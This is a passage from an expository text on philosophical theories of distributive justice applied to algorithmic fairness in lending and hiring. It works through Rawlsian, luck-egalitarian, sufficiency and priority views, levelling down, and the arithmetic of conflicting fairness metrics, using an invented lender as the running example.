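Each firm, looking only at its own decision, picks the equal model because the worse-off person gets 4 instead of 3. Ana and Ben each get 8 in total. If both firms had picked the unequal models, Ana would have had 12 and Ben 11. Each firm raised the minimum in its own decision, but together they lowered the overall minimum from 11 to 8. Ulrik Franke's 2024 article *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* makes this criticism of the whole approach.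 It shows that a firm cannot tell whether it is helping the worst off without knowing what other institutions do, though it does not show that firms always do harm by following the principle.

### Attempts at a Rawlsian rule for models

Several writers have tried to derive a rule for models anyway. Leben's *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) covers "maximise the minimum" as one of several principles that developers could adopt. Others include maximising total welfare and dividing shares equally or in proportion to contribution or effort. To maximise the minimum, developers would assign a value to each possible result, such as a wrongly refused loan, and choose the model whose worst result is least bad. Leben concluded that whether a model is fair always depends on which principle one applies, and he did not argue that maximising the minimum was the correct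 one.

His later book, *AI Fairness* (2025), takes a firmer position. According to Miller's *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice*, the book draws on Rawls for a theory whose principles include autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact. Under this theory, a model must reach a minimally acceptable level of accuracy, avoid irrelevant attributes and provide equal opportunity.

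Buijsman gives different rules for jobs and for loans. Jobs are positions in Rawls's sense, so fair equality of opportunity governs them. For these he recommends demographic parity, usually conditional on legitimate features, on the assumption that talent is equally common in every group. Loans fall under the difference principle, so a lender should choose the model that leaves the worst off with the highest absolute welfare. He argues that the most harmful mistake in lending is the false positive, a loan to someone who cannot repay it. He concludes that lenders should focus on the false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters who get loans.

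For example, if group B is the worst-off group, the invented lender could compare three policies for it, using Liu and colleagues' figures, in which a credit score rises 75 points when a loan is repaid and falls 150 points after a default.

| Who in B gets a loan | Acceptance rate | Average change in score across B | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants at 90% | 30% | +15.75 | 8.3% |
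| Applicants at 90% and 70% | 60% | +18 | 33.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | −6 | 100% |

On these figures the difference principle favours the middle policy. That policy would cut the lender's expected profit from 450 units to 300, which Buijsman would allow as long as the bank stayed solvent. But his advice about false positives could support either equalising their rates across groups or minimising their number, and the middle policy does only the first. It brings B's false positive rate much closer to group A's 28.6%, but quadruples the number of bad loans in B, from 30 to 120. Buijsman concedes that a lender could minimise false positives by making hardly any loans. A lender that can estimate the effect on borrowers' welfare should use the estimate directly.

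Such estimates are hard to make. Buijsman discusses a study of American mortgage applications by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, who used fairness techniques to shrink a gap in approval rates from 17.4% to 1.46%. The number of approved Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, their average loan fell from $258,280 to $163,820, and the overall false positive rate rose by 362%. Buijsman infers that many of the new borrowers would probably have ended up in debt, so Black applicants may have been worse off on balance. That inference depends on how false positives were defined. Mortgage application records usually show whether the lender approved the application, not whether the borrower repaid. If the study used records of this kind, some of the false positives were people whom an earlier lender had refused but who could have repaid.

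These writers also disagree about who the worst off are. Heidari and colleagues propose maximising the average welfare of whichever group in the data does worst. Buijsman means the worst off in society as a whole, which includes poor people who belong to no legally protected group. The writers also treat accuracy differently. Heidari and colleagues limit the model's error and Leben's book sets a minimum accuracy, while Buijsman would let accuracy fall as long as the worst off gained.

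Schultz doubts that any model can be fair in Rawls's sense. Rawls thought of citizens as free, meaning able to form and revise their own aims and to make claims on one another. Schultz argues that a system that works by predicting what people will do cannot treat them as free, and that adding a human reviewer makes no difference if the reviewer's only reason is the model's output. This seems too strong. A friend who declines to lend money to someone who has never paid it back is also making a prediction, and can still regard that person as able to change. But Schultz is right that a refused applicant is owed a reason they can dispute, and a probability alone does not give them one.

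### Luck, choice and Roemer's formula

Fair equality of opportunity allows talented people to do better than others, although Rawls thought that nobody deserves their natural talents. He relied on the difference principle to limit how much the talented could gain. Luck egalitarians wanted to deal with luck more directly, and held that inequalities are unjust when they come from luck and acceptable when they come from choice. Ronald Dworkin laid the groundwork for this view in 1981 by separating option luck, which is how deliberate gambles turn out, from brute luck, which is all other luck. Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen developed it in 1989. Dworkin wanted to equalise resources, Arneson opportunities for welfare, and Cohen access to advantage, which covers both.

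Suppose two borrowers each miss three payments, one after losing money at a casino and the other after being laid off when a factory closed. A luck egalitarian would hold only the gambler responsible. But the factory worker's case is less clear if the worker chose not to buy affordable unemployment insurance, because under Dworkin's distinction the loss was then partly option luck.

A lender cannot investigate every missed payment like this, but the economist John Roemer proposed a method that does not require it. He sorted people into types whose members share the same circumstances beyond their control, such as their parents' wealth, and measured each person's effort by their rank within their type. He reasoned that if people from poor families pay late more often on average, that average reflects their circumstances, and no individual is to blame for it.

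In this example, five of the ten applicants have families who could cover a missed wage, and five have families who could not. The table shows how many of their last 24 bills each applicant paid on time.

| Rank within type | Families with savings | Families without savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 22 |
| 2 | 23 | 20 |
| 3 | 22 | 18 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 18 | 10 |

A lender with six loans to make could set a cutoff of 20 payments, and would then lend to four people whose families have savings and two whose families do not. Under Roemer's method, people at the same rank within their type have made the same effort, so 18 payments without family savings count for as much as 22 with them. The lender would accept the top three in each type.

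Ideally, a policy would make the worse-off type as well off as possible at every rank. Usually no single policy is best at all ranks, so one of Roemer's compromises is to choose the policy φ that maximises

the average over all ranks π of min over types t of v(t, π, φ)

where v is the expected benefit to someone of type t at rank π. If a loan is worth 1 and a refusal 0, the uniform cutoff gives the worse-off type 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 at the five ranks, an average of 0.4. Accepting the top three in each type gives 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.6, with the same number of loans.

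But a loan isn't always worth 1 to the borrower. By Liu and colleagues' figures, a loan will on average harm the borrower with 18 payments and no family savings if their chance of repaying is less than two-thirds. Their rank shows how hard they tried compared with people like them, but they may still be unable to repay.

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* describes another drawback of Roemer's method as an apples and oranges problem. The lender ends up comparing people with very different records. It accepts an applicant with 18 payments but refuses one with 20, and it refuses another with 18 because their family has savings.

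The method also assumes that every difference within a type reflects effort, for which people are responsible. A borrower who missed payments while in hospital drops down the ranking along with borrowers who were careless. The lender could create a separate type for people with serious illnesses, and another for people who care for sick relatives, but if it kept dividing, each type would eventually contain one person, with nobody to rank them against. Roemer proposed that societies decide democratically which circumstances should count.

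### The moral assumptions behind the metrics

Heidari and colleagues used these theories to work out what someone has to believe for a given fairness metric to measure equality of opportunity. They define a person's advantage from a model as

u = a − d

where a is what the person actually gets and d is what they ought to get, given only the things they are accountable for. A model provides equality of opportunity if people who are equally accountable have the same chances of each level of advantage, whatever their group. In the version that Heidari and colleagues call Rawlsian, being equally accountable means having the same d. In Roemer's version it means having the same rank of d within one's group. They illustrate the difference with two women who have 5 and 3 years of education and two men who have 7 and 5. The Rawlsian version gives equal job prospects to the woman and the man with 5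 years. Roemer's gives equal prospects to the woman with 5 and the man with 7, because each is the most educated of their gender.

Different assumptions about a and d then produce different metrics.

| Metric | What a person ought to get (d) | What a person gets (a) | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The model's decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | The true outcome | The model's decision | Rawlsian |
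| Equal accuracy in each group | The same for everyone | The model's error | Rawlsian |
| Predictive parity | The model's prediction | The true outcome | Roemer's |

A lender that uses equalized odds therefore assumes that people who would repay are all as deserving as one another, and that the same is true among people who would default. This assumption is doubtful if some people would default only because of a past injustice. A would-be repayer who gets no loan has an advantage of −1. The invented lender fails equalized odds because would-be repayers in group B are refused loans more often than those in group A. Equal accuracy is more plainly flawed because it counts a loan wrongly given and a loan wrongly refused as the same kind of error.

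Predictive parity is the only one of the four that fits Roemer's version, because d depends on the model, which the Rawlsian version does not allow. Heidari and colleagues use a stricter form of the metric, which applies to refused applicants as well as accepted ones. The invented lender meets it for accepted applicants but not for refused ones, because 62.5% of the people it refused in A would have repaid, compared with 52.9% in B.

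Justifying the metric in this way requires holding people accountable for their predicted risk. Heidari and colleagues defend this for drunk driving, where the law punishes equally dangerous drivers alike although only some of them crash. It is much harder to defend for the Finnish customer, whose score depended on language and place of residence. The other assumption, that the benefit to a person is the true outcome, also fits lending badly, because applicants who would have repaid get no benefit from that if the lender refuses them.

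On this reading, the proofs that metrics conflict are less troubling than they look, because in most settings at most one of the conflicting metrics is acceptable. Under equalized odds, people are accountable for what they would do, while under predictive parity they are accountable for what the model predicts. Rawls would not necessarily have endorsed a metric that is Rawlsian in this sense. Demographic parity, for example, counts as Rawlsian only if everyone ought to get the same result from the lender, which nothing in Rawls's principles implies.

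### Equality as standing

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that luck egalitarians had misunderstood what equality is for. She objected that a society run on their principles would abandon an uninsured driver injured by driving recklessly, since the injury followed from a choice. It would also insult the people it helped by compensating them for being inferior, and its officials would have to pry into people's lives to decide who was to blame for their misfortunes. Anderson held that equality is about how people relate to one another. In a society of equals, nobody dominates or looks down on anyone else, and everyone has what they need to take part as a citizen.

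Anderson's objections apply to a lender that followed Roemer. It would have to ask whether an applicant's parents had savings, and might then tell the applicant that it had relaxed its standards for someone of their background, which some applicants would like less than a refusal. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) draws from Anderson the lesson that fairness depends on the moral conduct of the people involved, which statistics cannot capture.

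Anderson's approach also explains wrongs that do not show up in how loans or jobs are distributed. Smuha describes how the Netherlands assessed claims for childcare benefits with risk-scoring algorithms that relied on the prejudiced assumption that ethnic minorities and people in poverty were more likely to commit fraud. A family that received its full benefit could still have been under suspicion because of its ethnicity. In Smuha's view, a concern with standing supports giving the people affected some control over how such systems work, and more diversity among the people who build them.

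Relational equality does not settle which of two applicants should get the last loan. An applicant whom the bank treats respectfully but refuses still cannot buy the home. Social standing also depends partly on how jobs and credit are distributed, because someone who can't find work or borrow will often depend on the goodwill of relatives, landlords or a single employer. Relational equality is therefore better understood as a limit on how lenders and employers may treat people, and as a reason to worry about those who lose out repeatedly, than as a replacement for rules of distribution.

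### Many gates instead of one

*Bottlenecks* (2014), by the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, addresses repeated losses. If Williams's warrior society sent every child to a warrior academy from birth, all would have the same training and fair equality of opportunity would hold, but a child with a gift for music or mathematics would still have no way to a good life. Fishkin calls a narrow place like the warrior contest a bottleneck. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls them, from a weak preference to an absolute bar. It is legitimate to the extent that its gatekeepers can justify it. Fishkin gives priority to addressing severe bottlenecks, even legitimate ones, and wants societies to have many valued ways of life, with many routes to them and many different gatekeepers.

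Jain and colleagues apply this to algorithms. They argue that a variety of models, criteria or firms matters only if it gives different kinds of people real chances at things they value. They imagine a rich society where a single algorithm rewards 99% of people each year and excludes a different 1% the next, so nobody stays excluded. Ten firms whose different models all reject the same people would be worse. Rejecting applicants with gaps in their employment history may seem reasonable to one firm, but if every firm does it, people who stopped work to raise children or recover from an illness cannot get back in. No firm can see this from its own records, so Jain and colleagues want regulators to collect data on who gets rejected by every firm.

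In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that such rejections are wrong when they exclude people from a whole area of life without justification. Arbitrariness alone does not make a rejection wrong, even when the criterion fails to serve the employer's own aims. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but does not thereby wrong the applicants, who can apply elsewhere. A model can pick up an equally silly rule by accident. If the few Williams College graduates in its training data happened to default, it may mark down every later applicant from there. When many lenders use that model, those graduates cannot borrow anywhere. An arbitrary criterion cannot justify this exclusion, and even a criterion that serves the firms' interests may not be enough.

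Breaking up a dominant vendor might not help, because competitors often train their models on the same data. Creel and Hellman point to ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures on which separately built models make similar mistakes. They prefer to add randomness. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are well qualified, and two models each find nine of them. One model misses Juan and the other misses Alice. An employer that picks one of the two at random for each decision loses no accuracy. Juan has no chance at any of ten employers if they all use the model that misses him, but if each picks a model at random, his chance of being missed by all ten is 1 in 1,024.

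Hedden and Raghavan are still right that none of this creates more jobs, but it can change whether the same person misses out every time. In their example of three candidates for two jobs, suppose the jobs last a year. If both firms keep using one fixed ranking, the lowest-ranked candidate misses out every year. If each firm draws a new ranking at random every year, a given candidate's chance of missing out three years running falls from one in three to one in 27.

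Randomness helps less when every lender has good reason to refuse someone. Independent lenders with accurate models would all turn down an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying, and getting a loan by chance would probably leave that person worse off. A society that followed Fishkin would try to make loans less necessary, for instance through student grants and secure rental housing, so that people with poor credit scores could still get a degree or a place to live.

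## From a principle of justice to a decision rule

A society that offers housing and student grants to people with poor credit scores is trying to make sure that everyone has enough, a principle philosophers call sufficiency. Strict equality and priority to the worse off are competing principles, and a lender or employer could in theory adopt any of the three. None of them specifies how to set a cutoff, so someone has to work out what each would mean for a loan or hiring decision.

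### Equal shares, enough for everyone, or the worse off first

Strict equality requires whoever allocates a good to make people's total holdings as equal as possible. Kuppler and colleagues trace the argument for it to the equal moral worth of persons. People have to live under a distribution, so each of them should have good reason to accept it. Anyone who wants a larger share must justify it to the others, and until someone does, equal shares are the only legitimate ones. Critics reply that equal shares weaken the incentive to produce, and that a society committed to them would have to keep giving more to people who squander what they get. They also point to cases where equality helps nobody. For example, a strict egalitarian has to choose giving two people 1 unit each over giving one of them 1 unit and the other 10.

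Sufficiency requires that everyone have enough to meet their basic needs. Inequality above that threshold, such as the gap between millionaires and billionaires, does not matter. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, give an example in which ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. All ten would die if each received four units, but eight could survive if they received five each. The usual objections are that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that, under sufficiency, the smallest gain to someone below it outweighs the largest gain to someone above it.

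The priority view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit defended in the 1990s, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It gives no weight to equality as such, so it ranks an outcome where one person has 1 unit and another has 10 above one where both have 1. Unlike Rawls's difference principle, it allows a large enough gain to better-off people to outweigh a loss to the worst off. One objection is that small benefits to many comfortable people can therefore outweigh a large benefit to a destitute person. If a benefit to the destitute person counts ten times as much as the same benefit to a comfortable one, giving 1 unit each to 1,001 comfortable people ranks above giving the destitute person 100 units.

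Kuppler and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that a good is worth the same to everyone who receives it. This isn't true of a loan, which can harm a borrower who defaults. If the invented lender accepted all 2,000 applicants, they would have equal loans, but 570 would default. Refusing all 2,000 would be just as equal. Sufficiency supports giving someone who can't pay the rent a grant rather than a loan, because they would probably fail to repay the loan, which could push them further below the threshold. Priority supports lending to the poorest applicants first, but not where a loan would do the borrower more harm than good.

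A job seldom harms the person who gets it, so equality and priority would both tend to favour the poorest candidate, and sufficiency would favour any candidate without enough to live on. None of these principles is directly based on who would do the work well, which matters a great deal to a surgeon's patients. They are easier to apply to places on a training scheme, where the purpose is to help the participants.

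### The choices between a principle and a rule

Kuppler and colleagues distinguish prediction, which estimates a fact about an applicant, from allocation, which applies a rule of the form "give a person this amount if and only if they have attribute Y". Under desert, Y is whatever makes people deserving; under sufficiency, it is having less than the threshold; and under priority, it depends on how badly off a person is. A lender whose model predicts only repayment therefore lacks the information to follow sufficiency or priority, however accurate the model is.

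The next choice is what to count as a benefit. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* suggests asking the people affected, or experts, to put a value on each result. In its lending example, a loan is worth +10 to a borrower who repays and −5 to one who defaults. A refusal is worth −1 to someone who would have repaid and 0 to someone who would have defaulted. An applicant with a chance p of repaying can expect 10p − 5(1 − p) from a loan and −p from a refusal, so the loan is better for them whenever p is above 5/16, or about 31%.

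By Liu and colleagues' figures for credit scores, a loan breaks even for the borrower when the chance of repayment is two thirds. The invented lender has 500 applicants with a 40% chance of repaying, and whether refusing them protects or deprives them depends on which set of values is right. Scoring a mistaken refusal at −1 also assumes that another bank will approve the applicant. If every bank uses the same model, the penalty should be larger.

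Ignoring such values can hurt the people a fairness rule was meant to help. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) imagine a cancer drug whose side effects are worse for a patient than a year of untreated disease. A hospital treats only patients who are more likely than not to avoid the side effects, and fewer patients from a minority group qualify. Equalizing treatment rates would mean giving the drug to minority patients who could expect to be better off without it.

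The lender also has to decide whose benefits to compare. The framework limits the comparison to groups whose membership plausibly causes some of the inequality, such as women and men in a sexist society. Otherwise a lender could pass the test by choosing convenient groups. The framework also counts only how the decision changes a person's welfare, not how well off the person already was. This departs from sufficiency and priority. Rich retirees who gain little from a loan would count as worse off than poor students who gain a lot.

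Within each group, some people may have stronger claims than others. The framework's term for the feature that separates them is "claim differentiator", and in its example only people who would repay have a claim. People with similar qualifications do not always have equal claims. Binns describes an employer that adjusts a model because it favours men. A rejected man then points out that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. If those women had to overcome discrimination to get their qualifications, the employer can reply that their claims were stronger. Binns argues that apparent conflicts between individual and group fairness usually come from unstated assumptions of this kind.

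Then comes the pattern. Let U be the benefit to an applicant and J the feature that determines claims, so that E(U | J = j, G = A) is the average benefit that people in group A with claim j can expect. Baumann and colleagues formalise four patterns:

- *Equality*: E(U | J = j, G = A) = E(U | J = j, G = B).
- *Sufficiency*: E(U | J = j, G = g) ≥ t in every group g, where t is the threshold.
- *Maximin*: choose the policy that gives the worst-off group the highest average benefit. This is the pattern of Rawls's difference principle.
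- *Priority*: choose the policy that maximises k × (average benefit in the worse-off group) + (average benefit in the better-off group), where k is greater than 1.

Baumann and colleagues show that the standard metrics all use the pattern of equality but differ in what they count as a benefit and who has a claim to it. Under demographic parity, for example, a loan counts as equally good for people who repay and people who default. Under predictive parity, only accepted applicants have a claim, so the 1,100 applicants whom the invented lender refused do not count. A developer who picks any of these metrics has chosen equality over sufficiency and priority, perhaps without noticing.

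Finally, the lender must decide how far it may depart from the pattern, for example to protect its profit. In the framework's own test of maximin on German credit data, most of the policies on the frontier between fairness and profit would have lost the bank money. The framework includes no formula for how much profit a bank should give up.

Another reason is that real systems make errors. Hertweck and colleagues point out that theories of justice mostly concern individuals, and that no real system gives every individual what a theory requires. They recommend measuring how far the overall results are from the ideal, then checking whether the shortfalls fall more heavily on one group. Suppose the ideal is a loan for everyone who would repay. The invented lender rejects 250 of the 790 such people in A (31.6%) and 370 of the 640 in B (57.8%). On this reading, the equal opportunity metric checks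 who bears the lender's mistakes rather than describing a just distribution. That seems the better reading, since few would call accepting exactly 68.4% of the people who would repay, as the lender does in A, a goal in itself.

Hertweck and colleagues also warn against replacing "individual" with "group" in a principle. Suppose everyone needs 100 units to live on. In one group, 95 people have 101 units and five have 20, for an average of about 97. In another, 95 people have 99 units and five have 200, for an average of about 104. A test that required a group's average to reach 100 would fail the first group, where five people lack enough, and pass the second, where 95 do.

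### Five policies for one lender

The hypothetical lender could respond to the gap between A and B in several ways. Under each policy below, it keeps its scores and accepts the highest-scoring applicants in each group first.

| Policy | Loans in A | Loans in B | Profit | Share of B's would-be repayers accepted | Repayment rate in B | Defaults in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 600 | 300 | 450 | 42.2% | 90.0% | 30 |
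| Four-fifths ratio | 600 | 480 | 360 | 61.9% | 82.5% | 84 |
| Equal opportunity | 600 | 539 | 330 | 68.4% | 81.1% | 102 |
| Parity with more loans in B | 600 | 600 | 300 | 75.0% | 80.0% | 120 |
| Parity with fewer loans in A | 300 | 300 | 300 | 42.2% | 90.0% | 30 |

The principle of merit supports the single cutoff if merit means the chance of repaying. The principle of sufficiency also supports it if the people the lender refuses already have enough. Either way, a supporter has to believe that refusing someone does no harm that the lender should weigh against its profit.

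No principle singles out a ratio of four fifths, which is a rule of thumb in American employment law. Sufficiency comes closest, if one believes that an acceptance rate of 48% is enough for group B. Someone who cares about both equality and profit might also choose this ratio as a compromise.

The equal opportunity policy follows from equality among people with equal claims. Its supporters must believe that only people who would repay have a claim and that a loan is worth the same to each of them. They must also be willing to leave out of the comparison the 102 people in B who would default.

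Equality supports 600 loans in each group if everyone has the same claim, for example because an old injustice explains the gap in base rates. Priority supports the extra loans in B if B is the worse-off group and if, as Liu and colleagues' figures imply, loans to people with a 70% chance of repaying help them on average. But priority gives the lender no reason to stop at parity. The 300 people in A with a 70% chance would benefit too, and the lender would still make 150 units if it accepted them. It would then accept 90% of A and 60% of B, which fails demographic parity, although no applicant could expect to do worse than under parity.

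The weight k matters once loans are scarce. Suppose the lender has capital for only 900 loans and considers moving one from a person in A with a 90% chance of repaying to a person in B with a 70% chance. By Liu and colleagues' figures, the person in A would lose an expected 52.5 points and the person in B would gain 7.5, so priority justifies the move only if gains in B count more than seven times as much. With the framework's values, the loss is 9.4 and the gain is 6.2, so a weight of just over 1.5 is enough. Two people who accept priority can therefore disagree about this loan because they disagree about how much a default harms the borrower.

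### Levelling down

The policy with 300 loans in each group satisfies demographic parity but seems to help no one. Compared with the single cutoff, the same 300 people in B get loans, 300 reliable people in A lose theirs, and the lender earns 150 units less. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is the best-known objection to strict equality.

The lender could level down without intending to. Any parity policy with between 300 and 600 loans in each group earns exactly 300 units, because the gain on each extra loan in A cancels the loss on each extra loan in B. Software that maximised profit subject to parity could therefore select any of these policies. If a default cost 4.1 units instead of 4, profit would be 294 units with 300 loans per group and 282 with 600, so the software would level down.

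Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that this is a general fault of methods that enforce equality between groups. They call it "strict egalitarianism by default", because developers measure only the gap and so can only close it. It is most clearly wrong in medicine, where a screening model can equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve better. They object to losses that do nothing for the disadvantaged group. An employer with 40 posts is levelling down in this sense if it leaves posts empty to even out the hiring rates, but not if it hires fewer men in order to hire more women.

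Some egalitarians accept the implication. Hertweck and colleagues cite G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin, who defend equality as the best account of what justice is, before any compromise with other values, even when it requires levelling down. On that view, making 300 loans in each group could be fairer than using the single cutoff and still be the wrong policy, because people's welfare also matters. The position is consistent, but it does not support a lender whose software bases decisions only on the gap.

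Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. A regulator might require the lender to accept at least 48% of each group, and the most profitable way to comply would be the policy with 600 loans in A and 480 in B. A four-fifths ratio is weaker protection, because the lender could also meet it by cutting A to 375 loans and leaving B at 300. Baumann and colleagues suggest keeping the equality requirement but adding that no group may do worse than it would have without the requirement, which rules out the policy with 300 loans in each group. Minimum rates still allow differences between groups. If the minimum is 90%, a system that gives one group 90% and another 100% passes, and Hertweck and colleagues note that some people would still call the difference unjust.

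### Why the metrics conflict

Demographic parity at 600 loans each gives up predictive parity, since 90% of borrowers repay in A and 80% in B. Conflicts like this follow from arithmetic. For any one group, let

- p be the base rate, the share of the group that would repay,
- PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of accepted applicants who repay,
- TPR (true positive rate) be the share of would-be repayers whom the lender accepts,
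- FPR (false positive rate) be the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender accepts.

In a group of N people, the lender accepts TPR × p × N who will repay and FPR × (1 − p) × N who will default. Among accepted applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the number of accepted defaulters by the number of accepted repayers must give the same ratio, and rearranging gives

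FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

For the single cutoff, the formula gives the false positive rates that a direct count gave earlier:

- Group A: (0.79/0.21) × (0.10/0.90) × 0.684 = 28.6%
- Group B: (0.64/0.36) × (0.10/0.90) × 0.422 = 8.3%

Predictive parity makes the middle term the same in both groups. Because the base rates differ, FPR then has to be about 0.42 times TPR in A and 0.20 times TPR in B, so the two groups cannot match on both rates. The equal opportunity policy accepts 68.4% of would-be repayers in both groups and, by coincidence, almost the same share of would-be defaulters (28.6% and 28.3%). But it violates predictive parity, because the repayment rate falls to 81.1% in B while it stays at 90% in A.

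Chouldechova published the formula in her study of COMPAS, where a "positive" is a person who reoffends. In the Florida data she used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At any cutoff where the tool satisfied predictive parity, its error rates therefore had to differ by race.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores, before anyone applies a cutoff. They showed that calibration generally conflicts with two balance conditions: would-be repayers should have the same average score in each group, and so should would-be defaulters. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate p, the share who would repay. If repayers average y and defaulters average x in both groups, then p = py + (1 − p)x, so p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is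 the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too, unless x is 0 and y is 1. The invented lender's scores are calibrated but fail the first balance condition, since would-be repayers average 82% in A and 71% in B.

A model can therefore meet all three conditions only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. With equal base rates, a lender can meet them by giving everybody the same score, though that may be useless for lending. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. They add that the result applies to human decision makers as much as to algorithms.

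Decisions to accept or refuse leave slightly more room to reconcile the metrics. If no accepted applicant ever defaults, FPR is zero in both groups, and the lender can equalise TPR even if it wrongly refuses many people. The conflict also shrinks as repayment among accepted borrowers rises. With TPR at 68.4% in both groups and 90% of accepted borrowers repaying, FPR would have to be 28.6% in A and 13.5% in B. If 99% repaid, it would be 2.6% and 1.2%, a gap that many people might tolerate. A lender should calculate how large its own conflict is before concluding that it must sacrifice one metric for another.

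### Do the metrics measure fairness?

The conflict would matter less if most of the metrics had nothing to do with fairness, which is roughly what the philosopher Brian Hedden argues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reviewed eleven statistical criteria and defended only calibration within groups as necessary for fairness. If a score of 70% meant one thing for group A and another for group B, a lender that relied on the score would be treating people differently because of their group.

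Hedden's argument groups people by room instead of by race or sex. To apply it to the invented lender, suppose A and B are the waiting rooms where applicants happened to sit. The lender knows each person's true chance of repaying and ignores the room. It still accepts 68.4% of would-be repayers in one room and 42.2% in the other, yet it is hard to see whom it has treated unfairly. If unequal rates can arise without unfairness, then fairness does not require equal rates.

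Calibration is also a weak safeguard. Suppose the lender stopped looking at individual records in B and gave all 1,000 people there a score of 64%. The scores would be calibrated, because 64% of the group would repay, but with a cutoff of 80% the lender would refuse everyone in B, including the 300 people with a 90% chance of repaying. This is consistent with Hedden's view, since he presents calibration as necessary but not sufficient. The philosopher Lily Hu disputes that it is necessary. She argues that unless a model is perfectly accurate, it will fail calibration for some other way of grouping the same people, so a score never means the same thing for everyone. For example, a score of 70% might be right for both women and men but too low for homeowners and too high for tenants.

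Other critics reply that rooms are a poor substitute for real social groups. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. Their reason is that using such a model reinforces an earlier injustice. David Grant points out that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict success. Unlike assignment to a room, living in a poor area can leave a reliable tenant with no way to show a lender that they differ from their neighbours.

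Robert Long rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, but thinks decision makers should give equal weight to the risks and harms of error in each group. On this view, if people in one group have no savings and a refusal harms them more, the lender should use a lower cutoff for them.

Deborah Hellman treats unequal error ratios as a sign of possible unfairness, not as proof. Her view seems right about the invented lender, which wrongly refuses about four people in A for every bad loan it makes there (250 to 60), and about twelve in B (370 to 30). The lender weighs the two errors identically, and the ratios differ because the groups contain different mixes of risk, though an investigator might suspect that it cares less about reliable people in B. Hedden's example establishes that unequal rates do not prove unfairness, but with real groups they are a good reason to ask why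 they differ.

Kuppler and colleagues criticise the metrics for a different reason. They think developers should make predictions as accurate as possible and leave questions of justice to the allocation rule. Suppose an employment agency gives training to people at risk of long-term unemployment, and discrimination puts women at higher risk. A model built to satisfy demographic parity would hide that difference, and women would get less training than they need.

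This argument is strongest when a public agency gives more to people with worse prospects. A lender gives loans to people with good prospects, so an accurate model will pass on disadvantage unless the lender adopts a rule that corrects for it, which it may not want to do. Prediction also involves value judgements, because someone has to choose what to predict. Kuppler and colleagues also want everyone to face the same probability of error, which even the invented lender cannot offer. If it predicts that people with a 90% chance of repaying will repay and people with a 40% chance will default, it will be wrong about one in ten of the first group and four in ten of the second.

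### What a lender owes each applicant

All the standard metrics compare groups. The philosopher Joel Feinberg observed in 1974 that some claims of justice are comparative in this way, while others depend only on what a person is due, regardless of how others are treated. A lender that tossed a coin for every applicant would satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds, but an applicant with a perfect record could still object that the lender had ignored it.

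In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that researchers and activists have concentrated on comparisons and neglected claims like this one. Even if journalists had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, he argues, it would still be an open question whether a state may jail people before trial for crimes they might commit. His main example from the private sector is automated hiring. Some tools score one-way video interviews, and others score how long candidates wait before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one video tool, Retorio, adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face raised the score substantially.

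A tool like that could reject men and women at equal rates and still wrong them all, because their chances would depend on a meaningless performance. Narayanan adds that employers use such tests mostly to hire for low-paid work, such as retail and call centres, and seldom to hire the engineers who build them. A metric that compares men and women within one firm's applicants cannot detect this difference between jobs.

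Sufficiency and priority are noncomparative too. Whether someone has enough, or how much a benefit to them matters, depends only on their own situation. But both principles concern what people end up with, while much of what Narayanan describes concerns procedure, such as a valid test, an explanation, and a chance to appeal. A lender could give group B more loans and still offer no explanation to the applicants it refused.

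Narayanan may underrate comparisons as evidence. He concedes that public scrutiny of disparities has produced results, including Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener. A comparison can also uncover a noncomparative wrong. An employer that finds its test rejects twice as many women as men has reason to check whether the test measures anything relevant to the job. If it does not, the men who failed it also have a complaint.

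## Why people disagree about what is fair

People who argue about a refused loan disagree about many of the same questions as philosophers such as Aristotle and Rawls. Two people might judge the hypothetical lender differently because they hold different principles, or because they share a principle but have different beliefs about why group B repays less often. They might also differ because one of them belongs to group B, because they disagree about which information a lender may use, or because they heard the policy described in different words. It helps a lender to know which kind of disagreement it faces, because published figures can settle a dispute about facts but won't persuade someone who rejects its principle. Economists and computer scientists have run experiments that partly separate these causes.

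### Different principles

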